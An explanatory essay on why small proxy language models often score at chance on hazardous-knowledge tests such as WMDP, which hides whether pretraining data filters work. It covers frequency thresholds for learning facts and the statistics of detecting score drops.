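# Floor effects when testing hazardous-knowledge removal on small language models

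## Why a filter can appear to do nothing in a small model

Data filtering means removing text about a subject from a language model's training data before training starts, so that the model doesn't learn about it. Developers use it mainly against technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, especially a biological one. Training a large model is slow and expensive, so they would like to test a filter on a small model first. But a small model often learns almost nothing about the dangerous subject even from unfiltered data, so removing the text doesn't change its scores and the filter appears to do nothing.

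Researchers tend to report this floor effect in passing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of several sizes but gave medical exam questions only to the largest. In a footnote, they explain that in early experiments their smaller models, trained on unfiltered data, were "too weak to get any signal" on whether filtering had helped. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, worked at an even smaller scale. They compared filtering with their own method, which confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the model and then deletes that part. One limitation they list is that their models are too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a widely used public test of weapons-related knowledge. Neither team could use these tests to tell whether filtering had worked or failed in its small models.

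### How developers filter, and why they start small

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a program feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning is later training, on far less text, to change the model's behaviour or add a skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it later is hard.

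A filter acts on the pretraining text. Typically a keyword list or a classifier (a small program that sorts text into wanted and unwanted) marks whatever belongs to the forget domain, the knowledge the developer wants to keep out. The developer then drops the marked documents or, in the version Rathi and Radford favour, excludes single tokens inside otherwise harmless documents. The knowledge that should survive is the retain domain. A filter that deleted most of biology along with the weapons material would pass any test of forgetting and still be a bad filter, so researchers measure both domains. To see what the filter removed, they compare the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline, the same model trained in the same way on the full text.

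Filtering is attractive because knowledge a model never acquired is hard to bring back. Safeguards added after pretraining, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, leave the knowledge in place, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune the safeguards away. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer can't recall them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities. They say it is ten times more effective than defences added after training when an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful material. They also list cost, labelling errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data as drawbacks.

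Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and they suspect that implementation details matter a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks curating training data among the best available methods for making models resist tampering, but adds that nobody yet understands which capabilities it works for. Developers therefore have good reason to test a new filter before relying on it.

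Few developers can afford to test a filter on a full-size model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that pretraining alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of such a run, and may then have to start again. By contrast, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on two chips. Developers therefore train a small, cheap model, called a proxy model, and use it to predict how a choice of training data would affect a much larger one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines whether such predictions are reliable.

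### The floor effect

Suppose a developer trains two small test models, one on the full text and one on the filtered text, and gives both the same multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, with four options each. The model trained on the full text gets 26% right. The model trained on the filtered text gets 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

A floor effect occurs when scores already sit at or near the lowest value a test can show, so the test cannot register a decrease. Suppose an unfiltered small model scores 26% on a thousand-question test and the filtered model scores 25%, the score expected from guessing. The filter may have removed all knowledge of the subject, or it may never have been switched on, leaving both models with the same slight knowledge. The gap is only ten answers, and guessing often produces gaps of that size, so the two scores fit either explanation equally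 well.

The most a filter can be seen to remove is the baseline's margin above chance, meaning its accuracy minus what guessing gives. In the invented example, that margin is one point. To test filters on the biology part of WMDP, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters until the baseline reached 50%, which is 25 points above chance.

A developer who overlooks the floor can discard a good filter because it seemed to make no difference, which wastes some work. A much worse mistake is to look only at the filtered model, see a score at chance, and conclude that the filter works. That could lead the developer to use an ineffective filter in a full-size training run, where the larger model can learn what the small one could not. The floor also makes it hard to compare filters. If ten candidates all score within a point of 25%, their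 ranking is mostly noise.

The problem also arises outside filtering. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied how compression affects eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They note that models with fewer than two billion parameters often score near the floor or near chance. Every model that Rathi and Radford or Shilov and colleagues trained is below that size.

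### What WMDP measures, and what stands in for it

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a test of 3,668 four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) on behalf of a large consortium of academics and technical consultants, including the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most for work on filtering.

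WMDP deliberately avoids testing the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, and red is weapons knowledge, such as a cookbook for smallpox. WMDP tests the yellow level in between, which includes the expert virology involved in reconstructing viruses in the laboratory. Yellow knowledge is a precursor, neighbour or component of red knowledge, so a model that lacks yellow knowledge probably lacks red knowledge too. The consortium mostly avoided defensive knowledge such as safety protocols, since removing that from a model would hurt legitimate users. It also removed sensitive and export-controlled information, because a public test containing real recipes would itself be a hazard.

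A low WMDP score is therefore more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that real capability may require interpreting images and using tools, which WMDP-Bio doesn't test.

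Many experiments on small models do not reach the yellow level. They instead remove a stand-in domain, a harmless subject that a small model can learn. Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. They say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on dangerous capabilities. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on simple stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

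A filtering result may concern real hazardous capability, the milder knowledge in WMDP, or medicine, and applying it to another of these requires an argument. One weakness in that argument is that a stand-in may be a larger or broader subject than the hazardous knowledge it represents. Biology made up about 4% of the training tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues think this probably exceeds the share of unwanted material in practice. A survey by Casper and colleagues finds that filtering out an entire scientific domain seems to build a durable safeguard, whereas filtering out niche scientific topics does not. If they are right, medicine is the easy case. Success there is good evidence that a classifier can find a subject and that removing it from the training data makes a model worse at that subject, but much weaker evidence that a filter aimed at a few rare laboratory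 techniques would work.

### True floors and false ones

A baseline can score at chance because the model lacks the knowledge or because the test fails to elicit it. In the first case, called a true floor, the model never learned the facts, often because they appear too rarely in the training text for a model of that size. Fixing this requires a larger model, richer text, or a stand-in domain. In the second case, called a false floor, the knowledge is in the parameters and a better test is needed to detect it. A better test is far cheaper than the remedies for a true floor, so it is worth finding out which kind of floor is present.

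Question format is a common cause of false floors. An ordinary multiple-choice test labels the options with letters and expects a letter back. For a language model, matching an answer to its letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, gives the example of a school question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the lettered form, the model has to connect "iron" with the letter B and then produce B. In the cloze form, the model sees no list of options. The tester places each answer after the question in turn, computes the probability the model assigns to its text, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models fresh from pretraining need the cloze form, while larger ones can use the letters. A small model might well assign a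 higher probability to "iron" than to "quartz" and still score 25% on the lettered version.

The choice of test format can even reverse a result. Abbas and colleagues compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model by storing its parameters less precisely, and scored it on the same 2,000 items before and after. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points under one version of cloze scoring but fell by 13.6 points with lettered options. Filtering is a different intervention, but a before-and-after test of a filter relies on the same scoring rules.

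A treated model can also score low while retaining the hazardous knowledge, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Both kinds scored low on weapons-related biology. The team then fine-tuned them on unrelated Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores. That text was unlikely to have taught them virology, so they had presumably retained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores stayed low, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

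Rathi and Radford took precautions against both true and false floors. Even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks after training on ordinary web text, so they avoided a true floor by switching to an educational selection of web pages with enough biomedical material. To guard against a false floor, they also fine-tuned these models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, all in the same layout.

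The paper's footnote does not specify which floor the smaller models had hit, but the text loss results offer a hint. Text loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, so lower is better. Filtering raised text loss on medical articles across the whole range of model sizes, down to 61 million parameters. The small unfiltered models had evidently learned something about medical writing that the filtered models had not, and that the exam questions could not detect. It may have been medical facts, or equally the vocabulary and phrasing of medical articles, since learning these lowers text loss without helping a model pass an exam.

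## Why small models fail to learn rare technical facts

Rathi and Radford's smaller models learned something about medical writing but gave no useful signal on medical exam questions. A likely reason is that medical vocabulary turns up constantly in the training text, while any particular medical fact turns up rarely. How rare is too rare depends on the size of the model. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out that relationship and tested it. (They are a different team from the one behind the OLMES testing standard.)

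Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on nothing but short biographies and found that they stored about two bits of information per parameter, whatever their size. If ordinary training worked the same way, a model a tenth the size would learn a tenth as many facts, and a tester would still see an effect from removing knowledge, though a smaller one. But ordinary training text is mostly web pages. In the training data for OLMo 2, a recent open model, web text makes up over 95% of the tokens and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. Gu and colleagues built on Allen-Zhu and Li's work and found that when facts make up only part of the text, a small model can learn almost none of them.

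### Limited capacity as a knapsack

A model can store only a limited amount of information about its training text, and this limit is called its capacity. Gu and colleagues compare pretraining to packing a knapsack, where the best items to pack are those worth the most for the space they take up. The worth of a piece of information is how much storing it lowers the model's average prediction error over all of the text.

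Learning that "in spite" is usually followed by "of" helps a model predict far more documents than learning where an obscure person was born, which only a few documents mention. In a small model, common patterns like the first use up all the capacity. A larger model has room for more patterns, and it starts to learn rare facts when they improve its predictions more than the remaining web patterns would.

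*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate theory, in which models learn common syntactic patterns first and then progressively rarer knowledge.

### From the knapsack to a threshold

To make this precise, Gu and colleagues imagine an ideal learner that reaches the lowest loss possible for its capacity. It trains on a mixture of web text and a collection of unrelated facts, all equally common. The argument uses these quantities:

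- **M** is the model's capacity in bits. At two bits per parameter it is proportional to the number of parameters, so it can stand for model size.
- **r** is the mixing ratio, the share of the training text that comes from the fact collection.
- **p** is how often any one fact comes up within that collection. The product r × p is therefore the fact's frequency in the training text as a whole.
- **α** (alpha) describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. That loss follows the curve C + A/M^α, where C is the error that no amount of capacity can remove and A is a constant.

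Suppose the learner has one more bit to spend. Spending it on a fact lowers the overall loss by r × p. This value stays the same however many of the facts the learner already has, because they are equally common and knowing one doesn't help with another. Spending the bit on web text lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), which comes from the slope of the web curve. This second value shrinks as M grows, since a large model has already learned the most useful web patterns. The facts are worth learning once

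r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1).

When the facts are a small part of the text, 1 − r is close to 1, and M is the only thing on the right that varies between models. This gives the threshold frequency, f_thres, which is how often a fact must occur in the training text before a model of a given size learns it:

f_thres ~ 1 / M^(α+1),

where "~" means "is proportional to". The same inequality gives a threshold for the mixing ratio, r_thres ~ 1/(p × M^(α+1)), and one for model size, M_thres ~ (1/(r × p))^(1/(α+1)). Since α is greater than zero, the exponent α + 1 is greater than one, and halving the size of a model more than doubles the frequency it needs.

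The theory predicts a sudden change because all the facts are equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same model size. Below that size, the ideal learner's loss on the facts exactly equals the loss from guessing. Once its capacity exceeds the threshold by enough bits to hold the whole collection, it learns every fact perfectly. These are theorems about the loss of an ideal learner, and experiments must test whether real training behaves this way.

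### The biography experiments

Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They turned each biography into sentences with varied wording and mixed them into educational web text. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct. Guessing scores 0.44% on average.

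In one experiment they trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using 320,000 biographies and changing only the mixing ratio. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The mean accuracies were:

| Share of training text that is biographies | Accuracy of the 70M model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
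| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Models with 410 million parameters behaved similarly. Their accuracy stayed near zero at mixing ratios up to 0.3 and then reached about 80% at 0.4. These models trained on 1.28 million biographies, four times as many, so each person appeared a quarter as often at the same ratio, and results for the two model sizes can't be compared directly at the same ratio. When the team held the mixture fixed and varied the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%. The larger the share of biographies, the smaller the model that could learn them.

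A 70-million-parameter model has enough capacity to store these facts, so a lack of capacity can't explain the low scores. Each invented person carries about 46 bits of information, given the number of possible dates, cities and other details, so 320,000 of them need about 15 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the model can hold about 140 million. A model of this size reached 87% accuracy when biographies made up 80% of its training text. When they made up 20%, it could still have stored the facts, but training used the capacity for something else.

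Gu and colleagues tested whether the models simply needed more training by extending training at a mixing ratio of 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the usual length. By the end, the 70M model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. They also measured how much training a model needs to reach a given accuracy as biographies become rarer. The amount of training required rose steadily at high mixing ratios, but much faster below about 0.4. At 0.25, it was more than double the amount predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. The model might eventually learn the biographies, but the training would take too long to be practical for cheap tests.

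The effect also appeared in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with smaller sets of biographies. It extends to procedures as well. Small models failed to learn how to calculate the slope of a line until worked examples were common enough in the training mix. This matters because hazardous knowledge includes procedures as well as isolated facts.

### How often a fact must occur

To measure the threshold frequency directly, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups and gave each group's biographies a different frequency, some much higher than others. Biographies made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, they then found the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. Threshold frequency plotted against model size on logarithmic scales formed a straight line, as the theory predicts, with an exponent of 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283 and therefore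 a predicted exponent of 1.283, which is close enough to the measured value to support the argument.

The fitted exponent implies that for a model 100 times smaller to learn a fact, the fact must be about 200 times as common (100^1.152 ≈ 201). Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters can learn a laboratory technique that appears once in every 100 million tokens. For a 70-million-parameter test model to learn it, the technique would have to appear about twice in every million tokens. The predicted exponent gives a factor of about 370 instead of 200, so either figure is only a rough estimate. Either way, a technique that is just common enough for the large model to learn is far too rare for the small one.

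Invented biographies are an artificial case, so Gu and colleagues also tested released models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about Wikidata facts. Only the developers can count how often a fact occurs in these models' training text, so the team used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a rough substitute. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families. The fit across 30 models is also loose. When the team used it to estimate the size of GPT-4 from its answers, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The PopQA results support the general relationship, but a tester couldn't use them to predict which facts a particular small model will miss.

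### How training overwrites rare facts

The knapsack argument describes the best use of limited capacity, but it doesn't explain how training arrives there, since training adjusts the parameters to predict a biography better each time it appears. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that common and rare material compete for the same parameters in a small model. A rare example moves the parameters a little, and then a long run of ordinary text moves them back before the next rare example arrives. A larger model learns the common material well enough that ordinary text no longer changes the parameters much, so the change from one rare example lasts and the next can add to it.

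They first tested this on small artificial networks learning a mixture of simple tasks. They withheld the rare task for a while and then presented all the missed examples at once, so its overall frequency stayed the same. The small networks improved after each burst but lost the improvement before the next, while the large ones kept it. They then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on real text, adding two invented tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies. Wider gaps between examples again made learning worse, even though the total number of examples was unchanged.

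Huang and colleagues base their account on two invented tasks, which are narrow evidence for a general claim about knowledge, and they present it as only part of the explanation for why larger models learn more. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) independently supports their finding about forgetting. The researchers inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model had not memorised them. Copies spread throughout training had more effect, and the 8B model memorised material from fewer copies than the 1B model did.

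*Hubble* trained a much larger model, with 8B parameters, on 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens. The model could fill in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. Each biography appeared more than 30 times as often per token in the training data for Gu and colleagues' 70M model, which learned nothing measurable. The comparison is a little unfair because the *Hubble* biographies repeated the same wording and the prompts gave more help, but the gap is still large.

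### Whether the jump comes from coarse scoring

A popular reply to findings of this kind is that the sudden jump comes from the test. The reply dates from an argument about emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

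Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump from near zero. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, and the tokens are independent, it scores 0.5^5, or about 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact matching, and multiple choice that gives credit only when the right option is the most probable. When arithmetic answers received partial credit, the sudden jumps in the GPT-3 family became smooth improvements. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance.

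Coarse scoring is a serious concern here because Gu and colleagues score by exact matching and WMDP is multiple choice, but it does not fully explain the jump. Loss on the biographies changes continuously and gives credit for partial knowledge, so it would have shown whether the small models were learning them all along. Gu and colleagues checked the loss and found a jump there too. Accuracy on individual details also suggests that the small models had learned very little. Field of study had only 100 possible values and should have been the easiest detail to learn, yet at a mixing ratio of 0.2 the 70M model got it right 1.12% of the time, against 1% for guessing.

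Other researchers have found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed around 25% until a model's pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same point. Question format alone can't explain this pattern, because scores on a reading-comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models had become better at the task.

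*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random seed. Their results on an addition task fall into separate clusters, even under a continuous error score.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in an exact-match score is weak evidence of a jump in knowledge. Finer measures can detect more. In Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* experiments, loss on some Wikipedia passages showed that the 8B model had memorised something after training on 4 copies, while a test of verbatim recall detected memorisation only after 16. But if a fact appears in the training data far less often than a model of that size needs to learn it, there may be no knowledge for any measure to detect.

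### Blurrier thresholds in real text

The biographies Gu and colleagues used are far more uniform than real text. Each one gives the same five kinds of details in the same few sentence patterns, and in the main experiments every person appears equally often. A real collection such as Wikipedia mixes simple facts with scientific theories, and some of this knowledge is much harder to learn than the rest. Gu and colleagues expect each piece of knowledge to have its own threshold, which would make the total score on a mixed collection rise more gradually. They also lacked the resources to repeat every experiment with several random seeds.

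Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a gradual rise of this kind in released models. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Among 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, reference quality followed an S-shaped curve in model size and in the number of scholarly works on the topic. Fully verified references made up 30% of the output from an 8B Llama model, 63% at 70B and 72% at 405B. The larger models also recalled more obscure papers, with the median citation count falling from 2,419 at 8B to 806 at 405B.

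There was still something like a floor at the bottom of the curve. A 1B model gave nine political science references, and eight were the same book with different publication years. Smith and colleagues could only observe finished models, so they can't show that frequency caused the differences. References may also behave differently from other facts. Still, their results suggest that a small model will know some things about a broad subject and not others.

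The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that the facts and the web text share no information. Virology overlaps with ordinary biology, which training gives a model plenty of incentive to learn anyway, and a model that has learned some biology may be able to rule out a wrong option without having learned the fact being tested. Real hazardous knowledge could therefore be somewhat easier for a small model to learn than the biographies suggest, but nobody has measured its threshold frequency.

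### From a small model to a large one

Gu and colleagues warn, based on their results, that testing a small model on a small specialised part of the training data may give little or no indication of how a larger model will do. They didn't study filters, but the warning applies directly to them. If a hazardous fact is too rare for the small model to learn even from the full text, a flat score is no reason to drop the filter or to trust it. A larger model may learn the fact from the full text, or from whatever the filter missed.

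The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much a filter can miss and still prevent a model from learning a fact. Suppose a fact is just common enough for a 1-billion-parameter model to learn, and a filter removes 99% of its occurrences, making it 100 times rarer. The fitted exponent implies that a model about 55 times larger could still learn it from the remaining 1% (100^(1/1.152) ≈ 55). The 1B model would fail a test of the fact after filtering, but a 55B model might still know it.

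A large drop in the score can be misleading for the same reason, if the unfiltered model was only just above the threshold. In the 70M experiment, reducing the share of biographies from 45% to 25% cut accuracy from 58% to almost nothing. A filter that made the same reduction across all the biographies, replacing them with web text, would appear to have removed nearly all the knowledge while leaving more than half of the relevant text in the training data. A tester can raise the baseline well above the threshold by using a larger model or deliberately making the facts more common. Comparing several model sizes can also help show whether the filter's effect persists across them.

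## Working out what the test could have detected

The noisier the test, the further above chance an unfiltered baseline must score for the effect of filtering to be detectable. A tester can check whether the baseline scores high enough before training any filtered model, using only the baseline's accuracy and the number of questions. If the test could not detect the effect of even a perfect filter, there is no point in training the filtered model.

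### The share of knowledge removed

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The team used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining dataset for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed the documents that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Training on less text could by itself lower the filtered model's scores, so they drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool and gave both models the same number of examples.

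They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP and reported a chance-corrected score:

score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (baseline accuracy − chance)

With four answer options, chance accuracy is 25%. The score is the share of the baseline's margin above chance that the filtered model kept, so one minus the score is the share it lost.

At the threshold the team selected, filtering reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. This 2.9-point drop was 33% of the baseline's 8.7-point margin above the 25% floor. The team found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

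Without the correction for guessing, the same result is a fall of only 9%, because guessing alone supplies 25 of the 33.7 points. Even with the correction, the filtered model kept two thirds of its margin above chance. The corrected score also counts the whole margin as knowledge, although O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

### How precise the 33% is

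Chen and colleagues don't explain what the ±0.4 covers. Suppose it is one standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a score. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the chance-corrected score is approximately

score × √[(0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²] ≈ 0.055.

The reduction is then 33%, give or take 5 to 6 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 22% to 44%.

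But the published standard error of 0.4 points looks too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. One pass over WMDP's roughly 3,700 questions gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, twice the published figure. If the team left out the cybersecurity questions, which have little to do with their filter, it would be about 1.2 points. A standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions.

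The ±0.4 may describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to which questions the test happens to include, and repeated runs reveal only the noise in the answers. Alternatively, the team may have tested the model several times and counted every answer as a separate question. Four passes over WMDP would give almost exactly 0.4, but Miller warns against this calculation because several answers to one question aren't independent.

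With an error of 0.8 on each score, the 33% is uncertain by about 11 points instead of 5 or 6. The 2.9-point drop would still be 2.7 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the filter removed something. If the test used only the biology and chemistry questions, the drop would be 1.8 times its standard error. That is just short of the usual threshold for significance, although comparing the models question by question might strengthen the evidence. The filter probably worked to some extent, but the result is too uncertain to show how well.

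### Why the score breaks down near chance

Chen and colleagues divided by a margin of 8.7 points. Dividing by a much smaller margin makes the result unreliable. Suppose a baseline scores 26% on WMDP-Bio, which is one point above the 25% expected from guessing, or about 13 of the 1,273 questions. A filtered model would appear to have lost all its knowledge if it scored 25%, to have lost none if it scored 26%, and to have doubled it if it scored 27%. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the same model could easily have produced any of these results on a slightly different set of questions.

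*Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, explains why no statistical method can fix this. If the denominator's confidence interval includes zero, the true denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero and the ratio arbitrarily large, so a valid confidence interval for the ratio is infinitely wide. On WMDP-Bio, a baseline must score above about 27.4% for the chance-corrected score to have a finite 95% interval. Below that, a tester should report the two accuracies and omit the ratio.

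Averaging many such ratios may not help either. Franz notes that when both true margins are zero and the errors are normal and independent, the average of many ratios is as erratic as a single one. A tester with several pairs of models should therefore average the accuracies first and then divide once.

### The smallest drop WMDP-Bio can show

A finite interval can still be too wide to be useful, so the next step is to find the smallest true drop that the test would probably detect. The probability that a test detects an effect of a given size is called its power, and researchers often aim for 80%.

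1. **Error of one score.** At 25% accuracy on 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,273), or about 1.2 points. The 95% intervals in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), between 1.8 and 2.3 points on WMDP-Bio, match this formula at the higher accuracies of the models it covers.
2. **Error of a difference.** If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points.
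3. **Detectable difference.** To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, noise would push the observed gap below the line half the time. The true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to clear the line 80% of the time. The total is 2.8 standard errors, or about 5 points.

A baseline must therefore score about 30% for the test to detect even the total removal of its knowledge. To detect the removal of half, the baseline needs twice the margin over chance, which means a score of about 35%. The table gives the smallest share of the margin that a filter must remove for the test to have 80% power. The last column assumes that comparing the models question by question reduces the error of the difference to that of a single score, as it often does.

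| Baseline accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Margin above chance | Smallest detectable share, independent scores | Smallest detectable share, paired scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1 point | not even total removal | not even total removal |
| 30% | 5 points | about 100% | 72% |
| 35% | 10 points | 52% | 37% |
| 40% | 15 points | 36% | 26% |
| 50% | 25 points | 22% | 16% |

Even a mediocre filter would have produced a visible drop from O'Brien and colleagues' 50% baseline. Chen and colleagues' baseline was much closer to the floor. A tester who compared two models with the same accuracies as theirs on WMDP-Bio alone, treating the scores as independent, would find the 2.9-point drop statistically significant only about one time in three.

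### Getting more from the same test

Comparing the two models question by question costs nothing. Both take the same test, so if they tend to find the same questions easy, some of the noise cancels. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual questions. When r is 0.5, the error falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points and the detectable difference from about 5 to about 3.4. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the paired error is usually about the same as the error of one model's score, which is what r = 0.5 gives.

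Near chance, pairing may help less, since two models that guess independently have no shared variation in their scores to cancel. But small models may share biases, such as a tendency to choose the letter A, which would raise the correlation even if neither model has the knowledge being tested. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a formula that makes the effect of pairing easy to check. When two models have nearly equal scores, the paired error is about √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right and n is the number of questions. For two independent guessers, d is 37.5%. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median d was 12%. Two separately trained models probably disagree more often, because a compressed model is nearly a copy of its original.

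More questions also help, but halving the detectable difference takes four times as many, and a tester can't easily write several thousand new questions on dangerous biology. Discarding flawed questions can improve a test's quality but make it less precise. O'Brien and colleagues also used a subset of 868 WMDP-Bio questions, leaving out those that other models could answer without seeing the question. With this smaller set, the detectable difference near chance rises from 4.8 to 5.8 points. Related questions add less precision than independent ones, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error.

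Scoring by the probability a model assigns to the right answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, also reduces noise, but the benefit near the floor is easy to overestimate. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the average MMLU score was 52 times its spread between training runs with accuracy scoring and 348 times with probability scoring. Both averages include the score expected from guessing. Subtracting it lowers the ratios to about 1.7 and 1.5, so probability scoring had no advantage for these models, which were still close to chance on MMLU. On ARC-C, a science test on which the same models scored 40%, the corrected ratios are 17 for accuracy and 26 for probability.

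### Training more than one pair

All these calculations treat the two models as fixed. But training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. Two models trained on identical text with different seeds get different scores, and researchers with only one filtered model and one baseline can't separate that difference from the filter's effect.

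Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.57 points on MMLU and 0.80 points on ARC-C, which has 1,165 questions, about as many as WMDP-Bio. Other teams have found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when they are trained on the same text in the same order. In fine-tuning experiments, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that differences between runs were about twice the sampling error expected with 1,000 questions. A tester therefore needs to measure the spread directly rather than use a figure from someone else's models.

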